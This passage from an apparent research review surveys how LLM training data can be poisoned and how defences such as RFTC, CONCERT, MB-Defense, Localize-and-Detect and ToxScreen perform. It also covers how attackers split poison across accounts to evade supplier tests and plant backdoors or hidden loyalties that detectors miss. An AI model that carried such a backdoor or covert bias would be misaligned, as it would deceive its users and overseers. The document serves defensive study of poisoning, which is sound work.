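The team counts both attacks as 1.5% poisoning, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is only about 22 examples. If the team used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in Anthropic's dataset, the split attack needed about 450 poisoned items in total, compared with about 640 for DPO alone. A different split, which poisoned 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs, succeeded only 60.8% of the time.

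The strong results all come from a single attacker using the same trigger in both stages. When the team simulated two attackers with different triggers, the later one dominated, and with PPO neither had much effect. Two unconnected attackers are therefore unlikely to strengthen each other's attacks by accident. The more plausible danger is a single vendor that supplies both example answers and preference labels.

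Buying SFT data and preference data from different vendors would make this attack harder, at little cost to a developer that already uses several. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend a similar separation, after finding that a clean reward model rarely picked the planted answers. An extra round of clean training can also help. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between SFT and PPO, it largely suppressed the SFT backdoor and kept poisoned PPO from reviving it.

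Checks on raters would not reveal poisoning. A vendor supplying poisoned preference data could pass them with a normal rate of disagreement among its raters, and the data could also pass a trial in which the developer trains a clean model on it.

### When users do the rating

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users are preference data collected without a vendor. Users take no qualification test, a developer can hardly plant hidden questions in a private conversation, and usually nobody else rates the same answer. Rando and Tramèr warn that preference data is already hard to curate, and that automatically using feedback from millions of untrusted users could make the problem worse.

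Votes also get into public datasets. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned two datasets, including Stanford Human Preferences, which has 349,000 training pairs labeled using Reddit upvotes and downvotes. They added their own pairs and did not manipulate votes, but anyone with a few Reddit accounts could in principle have influenced some of the labels before Stanford collected them.

The clearest evidence on chatbot feedback is still the simulation by Hillel and colleagues, in which a few hundred votes were enough to poison a model. A developer can make this harder by limiting how many votes count from each account, as the *ZGCM-1* team did with examples from each software repository. It can also use the votes only to find conversations to review, and have trusted raters or a model judge the answers again. Honest votes would dilute the attack only on subjects that other people also rate.

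### Rewards from rules

Developers can avoid false preference labels by using tasks that a program can score, such as 17 × 24, because nobody has to choose between two attempts.

Sanderson and colleagues discuss one popular method of this kind, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a task, a rule scores each attempt, and training compares every score with the group's average:

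advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose that two of eight attempts give 408 and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

No outsider's preference enters this calculation, and Sanderson and colleagues conclude that GRPO is essentially robust to preference poisoning. But that robustness comes from the rules rather than from GRPO itself. A developer can also run GRPO with scores from a reward model trained on preference labels, and poisoned labels could then affect the result.

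Rules leave other openings for poisoning, because somebody has to choose the tasks and write the reference answers or test cases. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor through the tasks alone, without tampering with the rule. Insecure code also earns the reward if it passes its tests.

Rules also cover only part of what an assistant does, since no rule can decide which of two emails declines an invitation more graciously. Developers who leave such judgements to models, as the *Olmo 3* team did, avoid the risk of dishonest human raters but have to trust the models instead.

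## What do defences built against poisoning add?

A dedicated defence can use information that routine filtering doesn't use, such as how similar examples are to one another, who supplied them and how they change the trained model. But it has to find poisoned examples, which are much rarer than badly written answers.

### Finding 250 examples in a million

Suppose a set of one million examples contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean examples. It flags about 238 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, so only about one in 43 flagged examples is poisoned.

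Dropping everything flagged is a good trade-off for the developer. It removes 1% of the data, far less than the half that the *ZGCM-1* team discarded, and leaves 12 or 13 poisoned examples, too few for most of the backdoors described earlier.

Reviewing the flagged examples by hand would take one person about 340 hours at two minutes each, and a reviewer who has just read 42 harmless examples may well approve a poisoned one. The detector would also flag 10,000 examples in an unpoisoned set, so the developer can't tell from the flags alone whether an attack took place.

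Routine filters can do far worse. The developer would discard about 50,000 clean examples to remove seven poisoned ones at the rates Wu and colleagues measured for a perplexity filter on multiple-choice questions.

### Answers that repeat one another

Many backdoors teach the model one fixed response, so the poisoned answers share some text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, look for that text with a method called RFTC:

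1. A small trusted model answers every instruction in the dataset.
2. A program splits each supplied answer into sentences and compares their two-word sequences with the small model's answer. If any sentence shares fewer than a tenth of its sequences, the example counts as suspicious.
3. The program describes each suspicious answer by its words, giving most weight to those that are frequent in that answer and rare elsewhere, and sorts the answers into clusters.
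4. It keeps the most scattered cluster and discards the others, because answers that share a phrase lie close together.

The tests of RFTC used two sets of Chinese-English translations and one set of questions about short passages. The poisoned answers contained a fixed sentence such as "Get out of my way!" In the main tests, RFTC caught 96% to 100% of the poisoned answers with almost no false alarms, and the attack success rate fell from 80–99% to zero.

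Those results come from datasets that contained poison. When the same three datasets had none, RFTC still discarded 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the examples. It can also miss poison when only a little is present. In a set of 10,000 translations with 1% poisoned, it caught 99% of the poison for two types of trigger but only 65% for the third.

This defence would probably struggle with 250 poisoned examples in a million. The comparison with the small model wrongly flagged 11% to 15% of clean translations. At that rate, more than 100,000 answers would go on to the clustering step, and only about one in 500 of them would be poisoned. When Chen and colleagues skipped the comparison and clustered a set that was 1% poisoned, they lost 23% to 44% of the clean data.

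RFTC also needs tasks with fairly predictable answers. Two good emails declining a wedding invitation may share hardly a phrase, so the comparison would flag nearly all such emails. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers remain a problem. The method might find the Bluebird advertisement if its wording never changed, but probably not if five hundred recommendations each worded it differently.

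GraCeFul, another method from 2025, clusters examples by their gradients instead of their words and treats the smaller cluster as poison. Examples that train the same behaviour should produce similar gradients even if they are worded differently. Chen and colleagues tested GraCeFul as a rival to RFTC and found that it caught between 34% and 100% of the poison and wrongly flagged 2% to 21% of the clean data. In one case it caught 84% of the poison, but the attack still worked 62% of the time. GraCeFul's own developers might have set it up better, but clustering defences also failed on the *Phantom Transfer* data.

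### Words that appear too often

If an attacker adds the same word to many positive film reviews, that word becomes suspiciously common in positive reviews and stays rare in negative ones. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, score each word w by

log [P(w | positive reviews) / P(w | negative reviews)]

They then insert the highest-scoring words into negative reviews and check whether the trained model classifies them differently. In their test, "seriously" was the trigger in 5% of the positive reviews. It had the highest score, 2.71 compared with 2.34 for the next word, and inserting it changed about 91% of the negative classifications to positive.

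This test has the advantage of confirming the suspicion by experiment. But it used a model with only 80 million parameters, and it works only when answers fall into known classes, which most of an assistant's answers don't.

When the data has no classes, a defender can compare its word frequencies with those in a clean reference dataset. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tried this and two other defences in *Insider Training*, a 2025 study from the London research programme LASR Labs. One was to look for clusters of examples with similar meanings. The other was to have an LLM judge read the whole dataset at once to find suspicious themes, then check each example for them.

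In this study, an insider at the developer tries to bias Gemma-3-12B towards either turkeys or the United Kingdom while appearing to train it to be concise. The SFT attack works like *Phantom Transfer* and uses short answers from a model biased towards the target. In the RL attack, a quarter or half of the 500 prompts invite the model to talk about the target, and a tampered grader rewards praise. The table shows the percentage of poisoned examples that each defence removed.

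| Attack | Random removal | LLM judge | Word frequency | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, turkeys | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| SFT, United Kingdom | 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| RL, turkeys | 7 | 19 | 32 | 68 |
| RL, United Kingdom, prompts written for the attack | 7 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| RL, United Kingdom, prompts taken from Alpaca | 8 | 23 | 6 | 11 |

None of the defences weakened the SFT attacks. The RL attacks for the United Kingdom got weaker after filtering, but only about as much as after random removal, so the change may have been due to chance. The defences beat random removal only on the RL attack for turkeys. A large group of prompts about turkeys was easier to spot, probably because turkeys come up in 0.1% of Alpaca's examples, compared with 2.2% for the United Kingdom.

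Draganov and colleagues also ran the word-frequency test on a clean dataset of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach refusals. The test flagged 77.6% of this set, although they had set its threshold to flag 10% of ordinary data. The test for similar meanings flagged 13.6%. A developer who dropped everything the word-frequency test flagged could lose most of its refusal training data. Dropping flagged data looked less harmful in the base-rate example because that example assumed false alarms were spread evenly over the dataset.

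### Suppliers whose data does too well

Developers often record where each example came from, if only for licensing. Ren and colleagues use these records in CONCERT, their defence against poison that quality scorers favour. If a supplier provides n of the N examples in a pool and the scorer keeps k, we would expect about nk/N of those kept to be that supplier's. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement, gives the exact probability of a higher number arising by chance.

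In Ren and colleagues' pool of false facts, the attacker supplied 500 of the 5,500 examples, and the scorer DEITA kept 825 examples in total. Random selection would have kept about 75 of the attacker's examples, give or take 8. DEITA kept about 269, an enrichment factor of 3.59, so the attacker stands out clearly. A supplier with unusually good data would stand out too, and the researchers treat the result as a reason for closer review.

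An attacker with many accounts can defeat this test by dividing the poisoned examples among them. Suppose the scorer keeps 15% of a large pool, and one supplier submits 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned in a way that always passes. The scorer keeps about 235 of the supplier's examples instead of the expected 150, an excess of more than seven standard deviations. If the attacker instead splits the 100 poisoned examples evenly across ten accounts that each submit 1,000 examples, the scorer keeps only about eight or nine more than expected from each account, less than one standard deviation.

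When Ren and colleagues spread the poison over six suppliers, the detection rate was 48% for false facts and 34% for insecure code. With a stricter correction for testing many suppliers at once, the rates fell to 28.5% and 17%. An anonymous contributor to a public dataset can spread poison this way by opening six accounts, though a data vendor can't easily pose as six companies. The test also works only if the scorer favours the poison, and there is nothing for it to measure in a pipeline that keeps nearly everything, like the one for *Rufus-Air*.

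CONCERT's other part works without supplier records. It ranks the pool with the developer's usual scorer and with a second scorer, chosen because its ranking agrees least with the first. It then gives each example the worse of its two ranks, so an example in the top 2% for one scorer and the top 60% for the other counts as top 60%. The developer keeps the best examples on this combined ranking.

For insecure code, CONCERT cut the enrichment factor from 6.67 to 0, and the trained models wrote no insecure programs in 90 test tasks, in each of three runs. For false facts, it cut the factor from 3.59 to 0.67 and the loss of accuracy by 75%, though in a single run, and about 50 of the 500 poisoned examples stayed in. It also kept 96% of the good examples that DEITA would have picked from the false-facts pool, and 90% from the code pool.

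The combined rule was tested on only two payloads. Both times, the second scorer already rejected the payload, and for code it was the only candidate. Arbitrary pairs of scorers did not give the same protection. Ren and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the rule and submits the examples that rank highest on the two scorers combined. The rule still kept no insecure code, and the enrichment factor for false facts rose only from 0.44 to 0.56. They did not test an attacker who writes new poison to suit both scorers.

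The second scorer took about one GPU-hour for 5,500 examples. If compute time grew in proportion, nine million examples would need about 1,600 GPU-hours, which is little for a large developer. In principle, the rule can remove any poison that either scorer rates poorly. It would miss correct sums generated by a model that favours one football team, and probably also flattering answers that are accurate and well written.

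### What the examples teach the model

Suppose a tester notices that the finished model keeps recommending Bluebird butter. Training-data attribution tries to find the examples responsible. One small training step on example i changes the loss on the unwanted answer by about

−η (gᵢ · g)

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient for the example and g is the gradient for the unwanted answer. The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more likely training on the example makes that answer. LESS compares gradients for much the same reason when it looks for useful data.

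Because attribution measures an example's effect rather than its wording, it could in principle trace any of the five kinds of poison, even one that no reader would notice. But the developer needs an unwanted answer to start from, so attribution can't trace a backdoor that nobody has triggered. For a large mixture, the developer also has to compute or approximate millions of gradients.

Related tools describe what a group of examples has in common. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which applies attribution to PPO, uses a small network to break the data down into 32 features. GPT-5 then reads the 15 answers in which a feature is strongest and names what they share. The study labels mathematical and formatting habits this way, but a label like "recommends one brand of butter" would be useful to a defender.

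*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal features to examine preference data before training. The method finds concepts that appear significantly more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and shows them to the developer. It revealed an ordinary problem in the preference data released with *Olmo 3*. Training on that data made the model easier to talk into giving harmful answers than it had been after SFT.

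They also ran a poisoning test. They rewrote 5% of the SFT answers and replaced 5% of the preference pairs to give Llama 3.1 8B one of five traits, such as overconfidence or excessive formality. Then they tried four ways of keeping the trait out during preference training:

- removing the words that express it
- subtracting a score for the trait from the reward
- shifting the model's internal activations towards the trait during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it
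- adding an instruction that asks for the trait, so that the model attributes it to the instruction, which the developer later leaves out

All four defences reduced the trait, but removing words was less reliable for broad traits such as conflict avoidance. The defenders already knew which trait to look for, so the test shows that they could suppress the poison, but not that they would have found it. The comparison of concepts looks for differences across the whole dataset, so it seems well suited to finding a pattern across many examples but would probably miss a backdoor in a few hundred pairs out of 200,000.

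### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer can also try to break any backdoor in the model, most simply by training it further on clean data. Raghuram and colleagues did this with 20,000 product and service reviews, which cut the success rate of a film-review backdoor from about 75% to 13% on other kinds of review. But the attack still worked 72% to 86% of the time on the reviews that had contained the poison.

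In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose a more elaborate method called MB-Defense. Developers first poison their own data by adding four nonsense triggers, each to 1% of the examples, and pairing each trigger with a string of random words. This is meant to make the model handle all triggers similarly, including the attacker's. The developers then train the model to answer normally when their own triggers appear, and hope that the attacker's trigger stops working too. This step needs only 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand.

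Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca with four types of trigger and two payloads, insults and refusals. On Llama 2 7B, MB-Defense used 128 examples to reduce attack success from between 84% and 96% to less than 4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples left attack success above 80% in six of the eight combinations of trigger and payload. MB-Defense also weakened instruction following somewhat. Qwen3-8B followed 90% of instructions after training on clean data, but only 77% to 89% after poisoning and MB-Defense.

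Attack success depended heavily on the number of planted triggers. On a smaller Qwen model, it was at most 0.5% with four triggers, but between 39% and 97% with six. Kim and Lee think that too many triggers teach the model to respond to anything odd. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure whether the defence worked, and could only test the defence on backdoors of its own.

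MB-Defense can be used against insults and refusals that depend on a trigger. It was not designed for payloads without a trigger, such as the brand mentions in AutoPoison. Most suppliers could not poison anywhere near 20% of the data.

### Inspecting the trained model

*Localize-and-Detect* looks for poison tied to one task, such as verse that keeps mentioning Guatemala. The auditor compares the fine-tuned model with the original model, without seeing the training data. The method first ranks 141 tasks by how much the two models' next-token predictions differ. For each of the top three, it generates 90 answers from each model. It reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

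The study used 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on 1,000 clean and 10 to 50 poisoned examples. The method correctly reported the task for 56 of them. It did better on attacks that worked more often, reporting the task correctly for 45 of the 53 models whose attack worked in at least 60% of answers. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. These are good results for an auditor who knows neither the task nor the payload.

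The method's list of tasks has to include the poisoned one. When the team removed it, the method called 100 of the 108 models clean. Varied training data also made the search harder. The method named the right task for eight of 12 models when the clean examples came from 20 tasks, but for at most two when they came from 40 or 100. A real assistant learns far more than 100 tasks. Checking the top ten tasks instead of the top three brought the number of correctly identified tasks back to eight, but in the main experiment, checking ten led to false alarms on three of eight clean models.

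The method also relies on repeated words, so it missed an attack that varied its wording. It also missed two successful attacks that planted the word "Birds", because the original model already used that word often in verse.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study how to find unknown triggers. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

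Methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one, only strings that make many models misbehave. A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger stood out clearly in this ranking wherever the backdoor worked.

However, the team had put the planted trigger on the list. The result therefore shows that a defender who tried the right trigger would recognise it, but not that a defender would think to try it. Trying 24,000 single tokens takes about 3.6 million answers, which is feasible, but trying every ordered pair of them would take 86 billion. No such list would include a trigger that is a topic or a style of writing.

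Hughes and colleagues also found that poisoned models often became easier to manipulate in general. A developer could notice this without finding the trigger, and might then look more closely at the data.

### How rare was the poison?

The table compares what these methods need with the smallest share of poison in their tests.

| Method | What the defender needs | Poison it suits | Smallest poisoned share |
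|---|---|---|---|
| RFTC, by Chen and colleagues | A small trusted model for the same task | Poor fit, open harm or a pattern, if the wording repeats | 1% |
| Word test, by Raghuram and colleagues | Answers in known classes | Odd text and other trigger words | 1% |
| CONCERT, by Ren and colleagues | Supplier records or a second scorer | Whatever one of two scorers rejects | About 6% |
| Suppressing traits, by Bhalla and colleagues | Knowledge of the trait | A pattern of style or tone | 5% |
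| MB-Defense, by Kim and Lee | 128 clean examples | Open harm or refusals after a trigger | 20% |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | The original model and a list of tasks | A pattern of repeated words in one task | 1% |
| Token look-up, by Hughes and colleagues | The weights, the behaviour and a list containing the trigger | Odd text and other short triggers | 1% |

The 250 examples in a million would be 0.025% of the data, one-fortieth of the smallest share in the table. The low share matters most for methods that search the dataset, since their false alarms grow with the amount of clean data. It may matter less for methods that inspect the model, because a working backdoor produces the same behaviour however much clean data the model was trained on.

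None of these methods has been shown to find the fifth kind of poison, which leaves nothing for a reader to notice. The closest test was against the SFT attack by Draganov and colleagues. The best defence removed 16% of the data, and the attack worked as well as before.

### Keeping a record of the data

Filters can't stop somebody from adding data after they have run. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, is concerned with outside hackers, employees and AI systems that might do this to make a powerful model secretly loyal to one person. It recommends that companies:

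- keep a tamper-proof record of everything a model trains on
- filter that data, or save it to guide later audits
- audit the trained model, both by testing its behaviour and by examining its internals
- make sure that nobody can swap the audited model for another

The record, like a checksum, doesn't show whether data is good or bad, but it makes several of the other defences more useful. If an audit finds a suspicious behaviour, the developer can use the record to trace it to particular examples, see who supplied them and check everything else from the same source. Without a record, the developer may no longer have the examples.

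According to the Forethought note, leading companies probably do only the audits reliably at present, and audits without records will probably prove insufficient eventually. The note treats this as a future problem because it describes such attacks as potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. It also proposes planting several passwords in a model and then training them out, much as Kim and Lee did with their triggers.

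Forethought suggests restricting who knows how a filter works if attackers can test their data against it until the data passes. That would be difficult for open developers, who publish their recipes so that others can reproduce them.

### Would the money be better spent on ordinary hygiene?

A developer with a limited budget could reasonably decide against most of these methods. Vendors have delivered a lot of spam but, as far as the public record shows, no deliberately poisoned data. Better quality control improves the model enough to justify its cost even if no one attacks. A detector that wrongly flags thousands of examples does harm every time it runs.

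Careful sourcing also works without guesses about the payload. A developer can have its own model write new answers, buy example answers and preference labels from different vendors, and limit how much any one supplier contributes. RFTC works only if the poisoned answers share wording, and *Localize-and-Detect* works only if its list includes the right task. Limiting each supplier's share requires neither, but the developer must know which accounts belong to the same person.

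One weakness of this argument is that stricter quality filtering can increase the share of poisoned examples in the data that remains, as DEITA did with insecure code. A developer would need something like CONCERT's second scorer to find out whether this had happened.

Trusted sources can also pass on poisoned data without knowing it. An honest publisher may have used a tampered model to write its answers, and an honest vendor may employ a dishonest annotator. Choosing suppliers carefully also doesn't protect against an insider who works for the developer, which is the threat Draganov and colleagues and Forethought describe.

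Some of the measures serve both purposes. Supplier records help a developer find careless vendors as well as malicious ones, and a second scorer costs little compared with training. Both seem worth having even if a developer considers an attack unlikely. Routinely clustering answers or searching for triggers is harder to justify, because each method covers a narrow range of attacks and has not been tested on poison as rare as a few hundred examples in a million.
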